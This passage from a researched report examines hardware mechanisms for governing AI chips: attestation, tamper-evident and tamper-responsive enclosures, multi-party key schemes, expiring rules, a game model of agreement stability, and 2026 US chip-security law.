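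Two arrangements described earlier depend on genuine attestation. An owner who could forge it might get a key server to release a model to an unprotected machine, or present a false statement that an approved classifier had passed a batch. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes this problem in two real services, the blockchain networks Secret Network and Crust. Both had relied on attestation to stop participants from interfering with one another's data, and a related finding meant that any untrusted participant could present an attestation.

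SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that Intel and AMD had both published advisories. AMD said it had no plans for a countermeasure because its product is not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and Intel took a similar position, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *Researchers unveil TEE.fail, a low-cost DDR5 bus attack*. Nvidia excludes physical attacks too. A repair would be difficult because, according to KU Leuven (2025), the weakness is in the hardware architecture, where software updates cannot easily reach it. KU Leuven, whose researchers had published a related finding a month earlier, also warned that an attack need not leave any trace.

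Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the threat these products are supposed to protect against. The manufacturers' position is defensible for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the bank can rely to some extent on the data centre's locks and guards. Under hardware authorisation, the guards work for the party that the hardware is meant to restrain, so the secure enclosure has to provide the physical protection that the chips lack.

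### Seals, cameras and inspections

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply whether someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing from the monitoring of nuclear materials, which uses seals and round-the-clock cameras. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery and no self-destruct mechanism, so engineers could build it sooner than one that reacts to an intruder. Data centres usually have cameras already, though inspectors would need some assurance that the owner had not edited the recordings.

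Seals are not perfect, and Petrie and Aarne mention reports that people can defeat some Cold War designs. They still expect it to be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Suppose a skilled team can open and reseal an enclosure so well that an inspector would spot the damage only once in 100 cases. If the team alters one device, it has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. If it alters 1,000 and the inspectors examine them all, the chance is:

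0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

If the inspectors examine only one device in ten, they see about 100 of the altered ones, and the team escapes detection 37 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each opening has an independent chance of leaving a mark. Inspections would not catch a team whose method never left one.

Tamper evidence is much better at protecting computing power, which an owner has to steal chip by chip, than at protecting a secret that only has to be stolen once. Each device should have its own attestation key, so that the authoriser can revoke one without affecting the others.

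*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI hardware. It compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect a breach of nuclear safeguards in time for governments to respond. The comparison works well for a company or state that has something to lose from discovery. It works less well for a state that breaks an agreement openly, because its chips would keep running while other governments discussed what to do.

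| Opponent | Suitable enclosure | What should follow an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Thief after weights or keys | Tamper-responsive | The device erases its secrets and raises an alarm |
| Covert company or state | Tamper-evident, with regular inspections | Inspectors find the damage, and penalties follow |
| State that breaks its commitments openly | Tamper-responsive, with permanent disablement | The accelerator stops working before the owner can remove the rules |

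### Enclosures that react

A tamper-responsive enclosure must detect an intrusion and respond without outside help. One common sensor is a mesh of thin conductors that runs back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills through the mesh.

Another method monitors the whole interior by radio. In the system described in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), one antenna sends a signal and another receives it after it has bounced around inside the casing. An alarm goes off if the pattern of reflections differs greatly from the expected one. The method can cover a complete 19-inch server without a mesh on every surface, which makes it attractive for large casings with air vents. However, Petrie and Aarne note that the published detection tests used only metallic probes.

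Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne propose placing them around the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently, so that disabling one central part would not stop it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that the protections should monitor one another, which would keep an attacker from studying and defeating them one at a time.

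The tamper sensors need a battery, or the owner could defeat them by unplugging the machine. The battery has to power them from the moment the factory closes the enclosure, including during shipping and storage. Designers also have to decide how the device should respond when the battery runs down. If it ignores a flat battery, an intruder can wait for the battery to run down before opening the enclosure, but if it treats one as an attack, a lawful owner could lose accelerators that sat too long in a warehouse.

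The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. To keep a thief from getting its keys and data, the device can erase them. Petrie and Aarne also want each accelerator to send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that staff investigate any device that stops sending it and do not put a compromised one back into service.

Erasing secrets may not stop an owner who only wants the computing power, because a chip without its keys might still calculate. Designers could make the chip depend on what it erases, such as a key it needs to start or the calibration settings for its connections. Other designs damage the chip itself. Capacitors inside the enclosure could release a destructive surge of voltage, which requires no change to the accelerator's main die and so suits retrofitting. The manufacturer could also spread thousands or millions of write-once antifuses through the chip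 that would make its circuits unusable when triggered. Petrie and Aarne think antifuses would be highly effective, but only a manufacturer designing a new chip could include them.

A more drastic response is to destroy the chip with heat or explosives. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) reports eight trials with small explosive charges. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The speaker's claim that the approach is reliable overstates these results, although some of the failures came from trying different arrangements. Connecting the charge to a tamper sensor and building a container safe enough to ship without a special licence were left for future work. Operators would also need permits, trained staff and a way to dispose of old hardware. Few would want thousands of explosive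 charges in a data centre if a voltage surge could also destroy the chips.

### Keys derived from the enclosure itself

An enclosure can also protect a secret without a battery by serving as the source of the key. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between enclosures, for example in the electrical properties of the mesh. At start-up, a circuit measures these properties and converts them into a secret key. Engineers call such a component a physically unclonable function, or PUF. If someone drills through the wall while the power is off, the measurements change and the circuit can no longer produce the right key.

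Without the key, the device cannot sign attestations or decrypt its stored data. If the manufacturer has encrypted the accelerator's firmware with the same key, the accelerator cannot start either.

This protection is weakest while the machine is running, because the key is then already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. A tool moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 20 centimetres in two seconds, far enough to reach a chip in the middle of a server, but only a tenth of a millimetre in a millisecond. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* therefore combines the two methods. Once the circuit has derived the key, it monitors continuously for intrusion and deletes the key and any decrypted data if it detects one.

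A key must also travel through wires and temporary storage inside the device, where a well-equipped laboratory might read it. Petrie and Aarne propose arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those parts without first destroying the structure the key is derived from.

Encrypted firmware has a different weakness: every accelerator of the same model runs nearly the same code. An attacker who obtained one readable copy, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer, could use it to restore every chip of that model whose enclosure had lost its key. Calibration settings measured separately for each chip would be harder to reuse. Petrie's embedded security blocks would also help, because they are built into the accelerator's circuits and would still require licences after the enclosure had failed.

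### The record of certified devices

For decades, tamper-responsive enclosures have protected cryptographic modules, the small computers that banks and governments use to store keys. The American standard FIPS 140 grades these modules from level 1 to level 4. At level 4, the enclosure must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase the unprotected secrets inside. The module must also stay secure when temperatures or voltages leave their normal range, since attackers may change them on purpose.

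In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four products that reach that level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM module. That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because neither company publishes much about its defences and a state that had broken one of the products would have good reason to keep that secret.

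A level 4 certificate also covers less than an authoriser would want to know, because it concerns only whether the module protects its secrets. A thief has little use for a cryptographic module without its keys, but an accelerator in the same state may still be worth tens of thousands of dollars to someone who can restart it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests extending the upper FIPS levels with requirements for high-performance chips and for leaks through signals such as power consumption.

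Much of the research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, which use little power and can sit in a solid block of resin. The greatest physical difference between these devices and AI chips is heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and an enclosure that trapped this heat would soon force the chip to shut down.

### Letting heat out without letting tools in

The enclosure can contain both the chip and its cooler, or it can leave the cooler outside. If the cooler is outside, technicians can reach it, but the protective layer between it and the chip has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the cooler is inside, the layer can be thicker, but the air or liquid that removes the heat has to pass through the layer or transfer its heat across it.

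An air-cooled enclosure is harder to protect than a liquid-cooled one because it needs large openings rather than narrow pipes. To remove 1,200 watts while warming by 10°C, air has to flow past the chip at about 100 litres per second. Water can do the same at about 0.03 litres per second, because a litre of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with a metal-coated foam. Air could pass through the foam's winding channels, but a tool would have no straight path, and a radio sensor could detect changes in the foam's shape. Pipes for liquid cooling could contain a similar barrier. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat through a heat exchanger in the enclosure wall to a second loop outside, so that no pipe would cross the wall. The closed loop would probably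 need its own pump, which nobody could replace without opening the enclosure.

The enclosure's cooling method matters because high-density machines such as the NVL72 need liquid cooling, while most data centres used air when Petrie and Aarne wrote. An enclosure that worked only with liquid cooling would suit new data centres but exclude much of the hardware already installed.

### How many chips to seal together

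An enclosure could surround one chip, a server, a rack or a whole building. Larger enclosures are easier to design, because engineers can use standard rack dimensions and need to know less about the accelerator inside. They also have fewer cables crossing the boundary. If the enclosure surrounds only the chip, all the chip's connections to its neighbours run through space the owner can reach, so the chip should ideally encrypt everything it sends.

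The difficulty with large enclosures is maintenance. If f is the share of chips that fail in a year and n is the number sealed together, and failures are independent, then:

chance of at least one failure in a year = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table uses an illustrative failure rate of 5 per cent a year. It covers three years, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* takes as the approximate working life of an accelerator.

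| Chips in the enclosure | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Expected failures in three years | Chips exposed by one breach |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 0.14 | 1 |
| 8 | 34% | 1.1 | 8 |
| 72 | 97.5% | 10.3 | 72 |

The true rate at which chips need replacing is uncertain. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted at a rate of about 0.2 times per accelerator per year. The replacement rate is probably well below that, since many interruptions end with a restart and some have nothing to do with the accelerator. However, the table covers only the chips, and the power supplies, cables and switches in a sealed rack can also fail.

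Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can open once the factory has closed them. A sealed rack could contain spare accelerators to replace those that fail. If 5 per cent of accelerators fail each year, there is about a 97 per cent chance that seven spares among the rack's 72 would be enough for the first year. For the same chance of lasting three years, the rack would need about 16 spares, more than a fifth of its chips. Spares work better in the NVL72, whose central switches let the other accelerators carry on when one fails, than in Google's TPU grids, where data passes from neighbour to neighbour and a dead chip blocks part of the route.

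If sealed racks prove too wasteful, technicians could open them under supervision. With tamper-evident seals, an inspector can watch the repair and attach a new seal. A tamper-responsive enclosure would need a maintenance mode that turns off its defences, and an attacker who learned to activate that mode could bypass them all.

Very large enclosures are also less secure, because a bigger surface has more places for a flaw and one breach exposes everything inside. An eight-chip server seems a reasonable compromise for a tamper-responsive design, since two-thirds of such servers would go a year without a chip failure. Whole racks are more practical for tamper-evident designs, because inspectors can reseal them. Petrie and Aarne also recommend putting a small enclosure inside a larger one, so that an intruder must get past one set of sensors to reach the inner casing and then has little room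 for equipment.

At the far end of the range, the building serves as the enclosure. The data-centre gateway described earlier comes close to this, but Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is already physically monitoring the site to ensure that no hidden cable or transmitter bypasses the gateway. Their design therefore still depends on physical security, though of a kind that guards and inspectors understand better.

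### Prototypes and the missing tests

Several groups are working on enclosures for AI hardware, but none appears to have published test results. Cankaya and colleagues cite Happel (2026) as an example of tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators, but the reference is to the website of TamperSec, a company developing such enclosures, rather than to a study. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h states that TamperSec's product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to AI chips and would stop attackers from stealing weights or disabling governance mechanisms. The post advertises for an engineer to design and prototype the tamper-detection layers, which suggests that important parts of the product were unfinished.

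Another team, listed in the PL Network directory, reports that it has demonstrated prototypes of open, tamper-proof computing hardware at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and has raised philanthropic seed funding. Its directory entry includes no measurements. Policy proposals have moved faster than the engineering. For example, the think tank IFP proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a guarantee processor directly to AI chips.

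*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls protection "tamper-proof" only if no relevant attacker has the skill or budget to defeat it. Nobody has shown that any enclosure for an accelerator meets that definition. Before independent testing, the most that anyone could claim is that an enclosure is "tamper-resistant", meaning that it is too expensive for some attackers to defeat, but not all.

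To test the protection convincingly, evaluators would give a specialist laboratory several dozen working units and a large budget, then record how many units it destroyed before its first success and how much each later success cost. The cost of later successes matters more for controlling large clusters. If the first breach costs $10 million and each further one $1,000, an owner could unlock 10,000 chips for $20 million, a small fraction of the chips' price. If each further breach costs $50,000 and half the attempts destroy the chip, buying unregulated hardware would probably be more attractive. No such figures are public. The microscopes and ion-beam machines that can image or alter a chip are becoming cheaper, which helps attackers.

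### Accidental triggering

An enclosure that destroys its contents when it detects tampering will sometimes do so by mistake. If each enclosure triggers falsely once in 100 years, a cluster with 10,000 individually enclosed chips would lose 100 a year, or about two a week. With 72 chips in each enclosure, the cluster would have a false alarm only once every eight or nine months, but each would destroy an entire rack. The average loss would still be 100 chips a year, but the rare, large losses would be harder for an operator to absorb.

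Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree. If each of three independent sensors has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance that at least one will trigger is about 3 per cent, while the chance that at least two will is about 0.03 per cent. But an attacker would then need to disable only two of the three sensors to prevent a response, which undermines Petrie and Aarne's reason for letting each sensor trigger a response on its own. Real sensors are also not fully independent, since a cooling failure or an earthquake could affect all three at once.

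A staged response seems more sensible. A weak signal from one sensor could pause the job and erase the temporary keys, which the owner can replace after an inspection. Only a strong signal, or agreement between different kinds of sensor, would trigger the chip's destruction. The delay before destruction would have to be short, since a determined intruder would use that time to continue the attack.

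A rival might also sabotage a data centre by heating the room or shaking the racks enough to trigger the self-destruct mechanism, without breaking into any enclosure. States that fear this may accept tamper evidence more readily than self-destruction, even if tamper evidence protects the agreement less well.

### Substitution before the chips arrive

An enclosure does not protect against tampering that happened before it was sealed. Between the factory and the data centre, a chip passes through packaging plants, board assemblers, warehouses and carriers. At any of these stages, someone could swap a part or divert a device before it has its guarantee processor. A substituted guarantee processor that approved every job would defeat the system, however strong the enclosure.

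People have already tampered with ordinary hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that took consumer graphics cards apart and rebuilt them for use in AI data centres. The paper proposes component pairing as a defence. Each part has its own identity, the parts check one another's identities at start-up, and they do not work in an unfamiliar combination. Pairing makes stolen or substituted parts much less useful, but it also complicates repairs, because someone with the right keys must approve the new combination when a technician replaces a faulty part.

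Sealing the enclosure as early as possible leaves less time for someone to swap the hardware. A casing around the chip itself could go on at the packaging plant, whereas one around a rack has to wait until the rack is complete. If the enclosure generates its own private key, the factory can record the matching public key, and the data centre can check on delivery that the same enclosure has arrived unopened. This check doesn't help if the swap happened before the factory sealed the unit or if the factory is dishonest.

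In *SoK*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) are sceptical of much of the research on detecting altered circuit boards. Many papers justify a new electrical measurement or scanning method with well-known stories of tampering, but rarely discuss implementation mistakes or how the method would fit into a complete security design. The same criticism applies to enclosures for accelerators. A sensor that detects every drilled hole in laboratory tests is of little use if a firmware update can switch off the circuit that receives its alarm, or if nobody checks the rack's serial number when it is delivered.

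## Who holds the keys and sets the rules

A well-sealed guarantee processor enforces any rule that carries the right signatures, whether the rule limits dangerous training or cripples a rival's industry. Protection against bad rules therefore depends on who may sign them and how many signatures a rule needs.

### Approval by several parties

In a k-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a private key, and any k of them can approve a change. The factory stores the n matching public keys in the guarantee processor. When an update arrives, the processor checks the signatures, counts how many different keys they come from, and installs the update if the count reaches k.

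If six states hold keys and a rule needs four signatures, any four states can impose a rule on the other two, and any three can block one because only three others remain to sign. In general, when a rule needs k of n signatures, blocking it takes n − k + 1 parties. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the number as n − k, which is one too few. In this example, n − k is two, but if two states refuse, the other four can still go ahead.

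| Signatures a rule needs, out of six | States that can block it | States that the others can overrule | Destroyed keys that end all approvals |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A thief who steals one key under the four-of-six rule cannot approve anything alone, but three states that wanted a rule could use the stolen key as their fourth signature. Destroying a key makes approval harder, because the five remaining states still need four signatures and any two of them can now block a rule. After three such losses, nobody could approve anything. Backup copies protect against destruction but increase the risk of theft.

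States could also hold different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think even some multinational companies might negotiate a vote. They expect every major state to insist on enough votes for a veto, because the others could otherwise collude against it, for example by slowing down a type of chip that it uses more than anyone else. They therefore prefer a small group of "approvers", all of whom must sign each new rule. Smaller states could share one approver's key as a bloc.

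Unanimity makes abuse harder, but it also makes the rules slow to change and only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* instead proposes a regulator that can lower computing limits quickly as algorithms improve. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's FLOP thresholds without full approval from Parliament. Six rival states, each with a veto, would struggle to change limits that quickly.

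The threshold has a different effect when signatures grant permission instead of imposing a restriction. No choice of k then protects both the owner from coercion and the agreement from a cheating member. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an operating licence could be valid with a signature from any one of several major states. An owner's chips would then stop only if all six states in the example refused to sign. But any one of them could also license chips that a treaty forbids, and a thief would need only one state's key to do the same. If a licence needed four signatures, three states could shut down anyone's chips by withholding theirs.

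### Rules that expire

An owner who prefers the old rules has no reason to install stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie would therefore give each update a limited lifetime. When an update expires, the chip locks or runs only a short list of always-allowed workloads. Their usual example is three months, but they suggest about one month for the first versions so that firmware fixes spread quickly.

Updates could also be voluntary, with owners proving which version they run and facing retaliation if they fall behind. But if chips cannot return to an older version, a state could delay its own update until its rivals had installed the new rules, and then be the only one not bound by them.

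Forced expiry creates a different danger, because every chip locks if all approvers must sign the next update and their negotiations fail. An approver that had secretly defeated the mechanism on its own chips could refuse to sign in order to shut down everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of approvers postpone the expiry of the current rules.

That remedy can also be abused. Suppose three blocs must all sign a new rule, but any one of them can extend the old one. They agree on a lower limit for training runs. One bloc publicly signs the new rule but secretly signs an extension of the old one, which it uses in some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer rule exists. Requiring two signatures for an extension would stop a single bloc from doing this, but two blocs could then make demands of the third by threatening to let everyone's rules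 run out.

Attestation of the firmware version would expose the trick on chips that inspectors can reach, but a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also propose keeping each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that refuses to sign two updates with overlapping dates. They leave the details to further research.

### Changing who may sign

Petrie and Aarne want an update to be able to change the conditions for accepting later updates, and different kinds of update could require different signatures. The parties need to be able to change these conditions to replace a stolen key or admit a new member. In the four-of-six scheme, however, four states could also change them to delete the other two states' keys.

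Requiring all six signatures for any change to the list of keys would prevent a state from being expelled without its consent, but if one key were destroyed, the list could never be changed, even to replace that key. Requiring five signatures would allow a replacement but would also let five states expel the sixth, because the processor cannot distinguish a lost key from one that the other states want to remove.

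Another way to limit future rules is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie note that optional updates work this way in practice, since owners install only what benefits them. A ratchet would prevent anyone from adding abusive rules later, but nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw or accept a tighter limit after a new danger appeared. It therefore suits rules that start out very strict, perhaps after a serious accident, by forbidding all large jobs and adding exceptions in later updates. Even then, better algorithms might eventually make the small, permitted jobs dangerous.

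### Owner, manufacturer or governments

According to Petrie and colleagues, the power to set rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

| Holder of the keys | What the holder can enforce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Its own promises, once it has locked them in | No effect on an owner who promises nothing |
| Manufacturer | Licences and updates on every chip it sells | One company, subject to one country's laws, can stop its customers' machines |
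| One government | Export rules and domestic law | It can coerce other countries and its own citizens |
| Several governments | An agreement between rivals | Deadlock, or a majority that turns on one member |

A manufacturer could start holding the keys soonest because it already signs its chips' firmware. In practice, its control may differ little from its home government's, because the government can order it to refuse a licence.

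A government that licenses each chip individually can single out any user. Aarne and Petrie describe a milder power, a region lock, which stops a chip that cannot prove it is near an approved server. Whoever owns the servers decides where chips may run but cannot discriminate between two chips in the same place. Unlike a region lock, individual licences could also help if a state hid chips from a treaty by reporting them missing. The other parties could regain some confidence if they could verify that those chips would get no more licences.

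The case for sharing the keys between governments rests on their mistrust of one another. Rival states will not restrict their own AI industries unless they can be sure that the others are doing the same, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that all of them would trust any single inspector. Hardware that can be controlled only by joint decision could replace the inspector. It would also keep any member from quickly dropping the rules. A state could still leave by making its own chips without the mechanism, but that would take long enough for the others to react.

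Aarne and Petrie also argue that a state that is militarily strong now but falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its forces while they still give it an advantage. They say a lasting vote on how everyone uses AI would give it a reason to wait. They add that governments will supervise AI anyway if they come to think it is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that shared control would be more transparent than each government supervising AI alone.

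This last argument is weaker than it looks, because the same processor works just as well with one stored key as with six. A government could justify paying for the hardware as preparation for a future treaty, then keep sole control of it. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting enforcement to specialised AI chips, never personal devices, and writing protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. These legal protections would mainly help citizens of countries whose courts can overrule their governments.

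### Would rivals keep the agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game model to ask whether two rival blocs would stick to such a deal. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. If one defects, the race restarts, and the defector wins with probability p unless a catastrophe, with probability c, ruins both sides. Winning is worth W times as much as the present balance of power, while losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. The defector can therefore expect:

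W × (1 − c) × p

The agreement is stable as long as this is less than 1. In their example, W is 1.5 and c is 10 per cent, so the highest safe value of p is:

1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

A bloc should therefore cheat only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would make such odds very unlikely.

The published summaries make the conditions easy to misread. The 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is a minimum, because a greater risk makes defection less attractive. The figures for the chance of winning and the size of the prize are maximums, because increasing either makes defection more attractive. The main text of Aarne and Petrie's report and the overview by Petrie and colleagues both print the condition on the prize as "≥1.5", but it should be "≤ 1.5", as in the appendix that contains the calculation. The summaries also round 74 per cent up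 to 75, at which point the defector's expected value is 1.01 and defection is slightly the better choice.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (c) | Agreement is stable if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. Whoever defects first should have at least an even chance of winning, so the agreement in the last two rows would collapse however quickly the other side noticed the defection. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that W would be somewhere between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that view and one in which states care little about further gains, but they offer no evidence that governments think this way.

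A second slip matters when the prize is large. The appendix gives the condition for cooperation to be stable regardless of p as c greater than 1 ÷ W, but the correct condition is c greater than 1 − 1 ÷ W. If winning is worth three times the status quo, the printed formula requires a risk of catastrophe above 33 per cent, while the correct formula requires one above 67 per cent.

The 10 per cent risk has somewhat more support. Aarne and Petrie cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Aarne and Petrie argue that the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race. But the model depends on what political leaders believe when they decide, and their beliefs may be very different.

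Other assumptions favour the agreement too. Aarne and Petrie admit that leaders would probably rather lose to a rival than see everyone destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3 rather than nothing, the 74 per cent limit would fall to 68 per cent. If instead the agreement still left a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the limit would be 70 per cent.

Fear of the other side is a bigger problem. Suppose the first defector would win 70 per cent of the time, which counts as stable in the model, and two simultaneous defectors would have equal chances. With W at 1.5 and c at 10 per cent, a bloc does better by defecting if it thinks the other is more than about 17 per cent likely to defect. Rivals who distrust each other could easily be that suspicious.

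The model is more useful for comparing kinds of agreement. If the hardware only verifies compliance, a bloc that catches its rival cheating can drop the limits at once, so the rival gains little by cheating. If the hardware enforces the limits, a bloc that has secretly found a way round them can get ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification would probably be more stable, although a verified agreement could collapse very quickly because everyone would still have unrestricted chips. Their analysis therefore counts against giving an international authority an off-switch, at least until the enforcement is very hard to bypass.

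### Objections to an off-switch

A mechanism that can stop thousands of accelerators is an obvious target for attackers. Nvidia's public objection in August 2025 centred on this risk. David Reber Jr., its chief security officer, argued that good security comes from several layers of protection and the user's consent, never from a single built-in control. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, he compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

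Expiring licences and multiple key holders deal with only part of the danger. An expiring licence needs no remote command that a hacker could imitate, and with several key holders, no single theft is enough. But the chips would still stop if an attacker destroyed enough keys or blocked renewals for long enough. Spreading keys among several states also gives no protection if a firmware flaw lets an intruder skip the signature check.

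The Clipper Chip, Nvidia's historical example, encrypted telephone calls. Two federal agencies were each to hold half of every device's key, so that neither could eavesdrop alone. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and make the officials' access useless. Splitting the key did not prevent this, because the weakness was in a check inside the device.

FlexHEG's proponents answer that its designs would be public, unlike Clipper's secret cipher. Aarne and Petrie recognise that publication may not be enough. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose specifications anyone could read. They therefore want engineers from rival states to design the hardware together and justify each choice to one another. Another difference is that Clipper's keys unlocked conversations,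 whereas an authoriser's keys only sign rules. That difference would disappear if the key holders signed an update that copied the owner's data.

Governments worry about coercion at least as much as hacking. Nvidia published its statement, in English and Chinese, a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives to ask whether the H20, a chip Washington had recently cleared for sale to China, contained tracking and positioning functions. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator also asked whether location features could act as backdoors into secure systems. Nvidia denied it. Neither report describes any evidence that the H20 has such functions, but a Chinese buyer has little means of proving that it does not.

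Security specialists think that location checks need not compromise a chip or its customers' secrets, according to TRT World. For enforcement, Aarne and Petrie propose hardware that neither of two rival blocs has to take on trust. Every output would pass through two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and the device would lock if they disagreed. Countries outside the blocs could rely on the device as long as the two blocs did not collude. The design is much better at preventing one bloc from secretly authorising computing than at preventing sabotage, because either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree on purpose.

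A buyer who fears coercion can also go elsewhere. Sharma presents remote disabling as a risk to national technological sovereignty, and a government that agrees will prefer chips without it, even slower ones. In December 2025, TRT World's analysts doubted that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 amid heightened scrutiny. A year later, Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. US export limits and China's wish for its own chip industry would explain much of that even if nobody feared remote disabling, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how many customers such a mechanism would drive away.

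Aarne and Petrie would address this objection by including every country that can make AI chips, and they point out that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced ones. This is a reasonable answer for a worldwide agreement, but it does not help a government that acts alone, since each customer who leaves also escapes its control.

### The law in late 2026

Petrie and colleagues expected export law to create the first market for flexHEG hardware. In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which set security conditions for certain data centres in a middle group of countries. From 2026, any of these centres running export-controlled models would have had to protect the weights even from rogue employees with physical access. Petrie and colleagues hoped that companies would build verifiable hardware to meet such conditions, that governments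 would then require it, and that an international body would later take it over.

The Commerce Department abandoned the first step about a month after the report came out. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, it announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it.

Congress has since focused on where chips are located. The Chip Security Act, introduced the same month, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

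The committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion within a year of enactment. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, which may be hardware, firmware, software or periodic on-site audits. This explains why news reports disagree on what the Act demands. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says it mandates location verification, while ZDNet Korea says it does not force companies to install location tracking or remote disabling. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, makes the fair point that inspections should be random, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

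A signal-based check is harder to evade than a scheduled visit. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go both ways, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it in another device that answers from a permitted country.

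Nvidia may have fewer doubts about such checks than the industry has expressed publicly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

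Nvidia's own monitoring software has moved from optional to partly compulsory. When the company introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, customers could decline it, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, did not expect it to do much against smuggling. Early in November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to use the tool if they wanted to be official partners. At that point the tool did not by default require them to share locations with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). Under the wider requirement of 30 November, described earlier, the tool will verify chips and their locations for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Jacobs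 describes it as purely a monitoring tool that cannot disable a chip.

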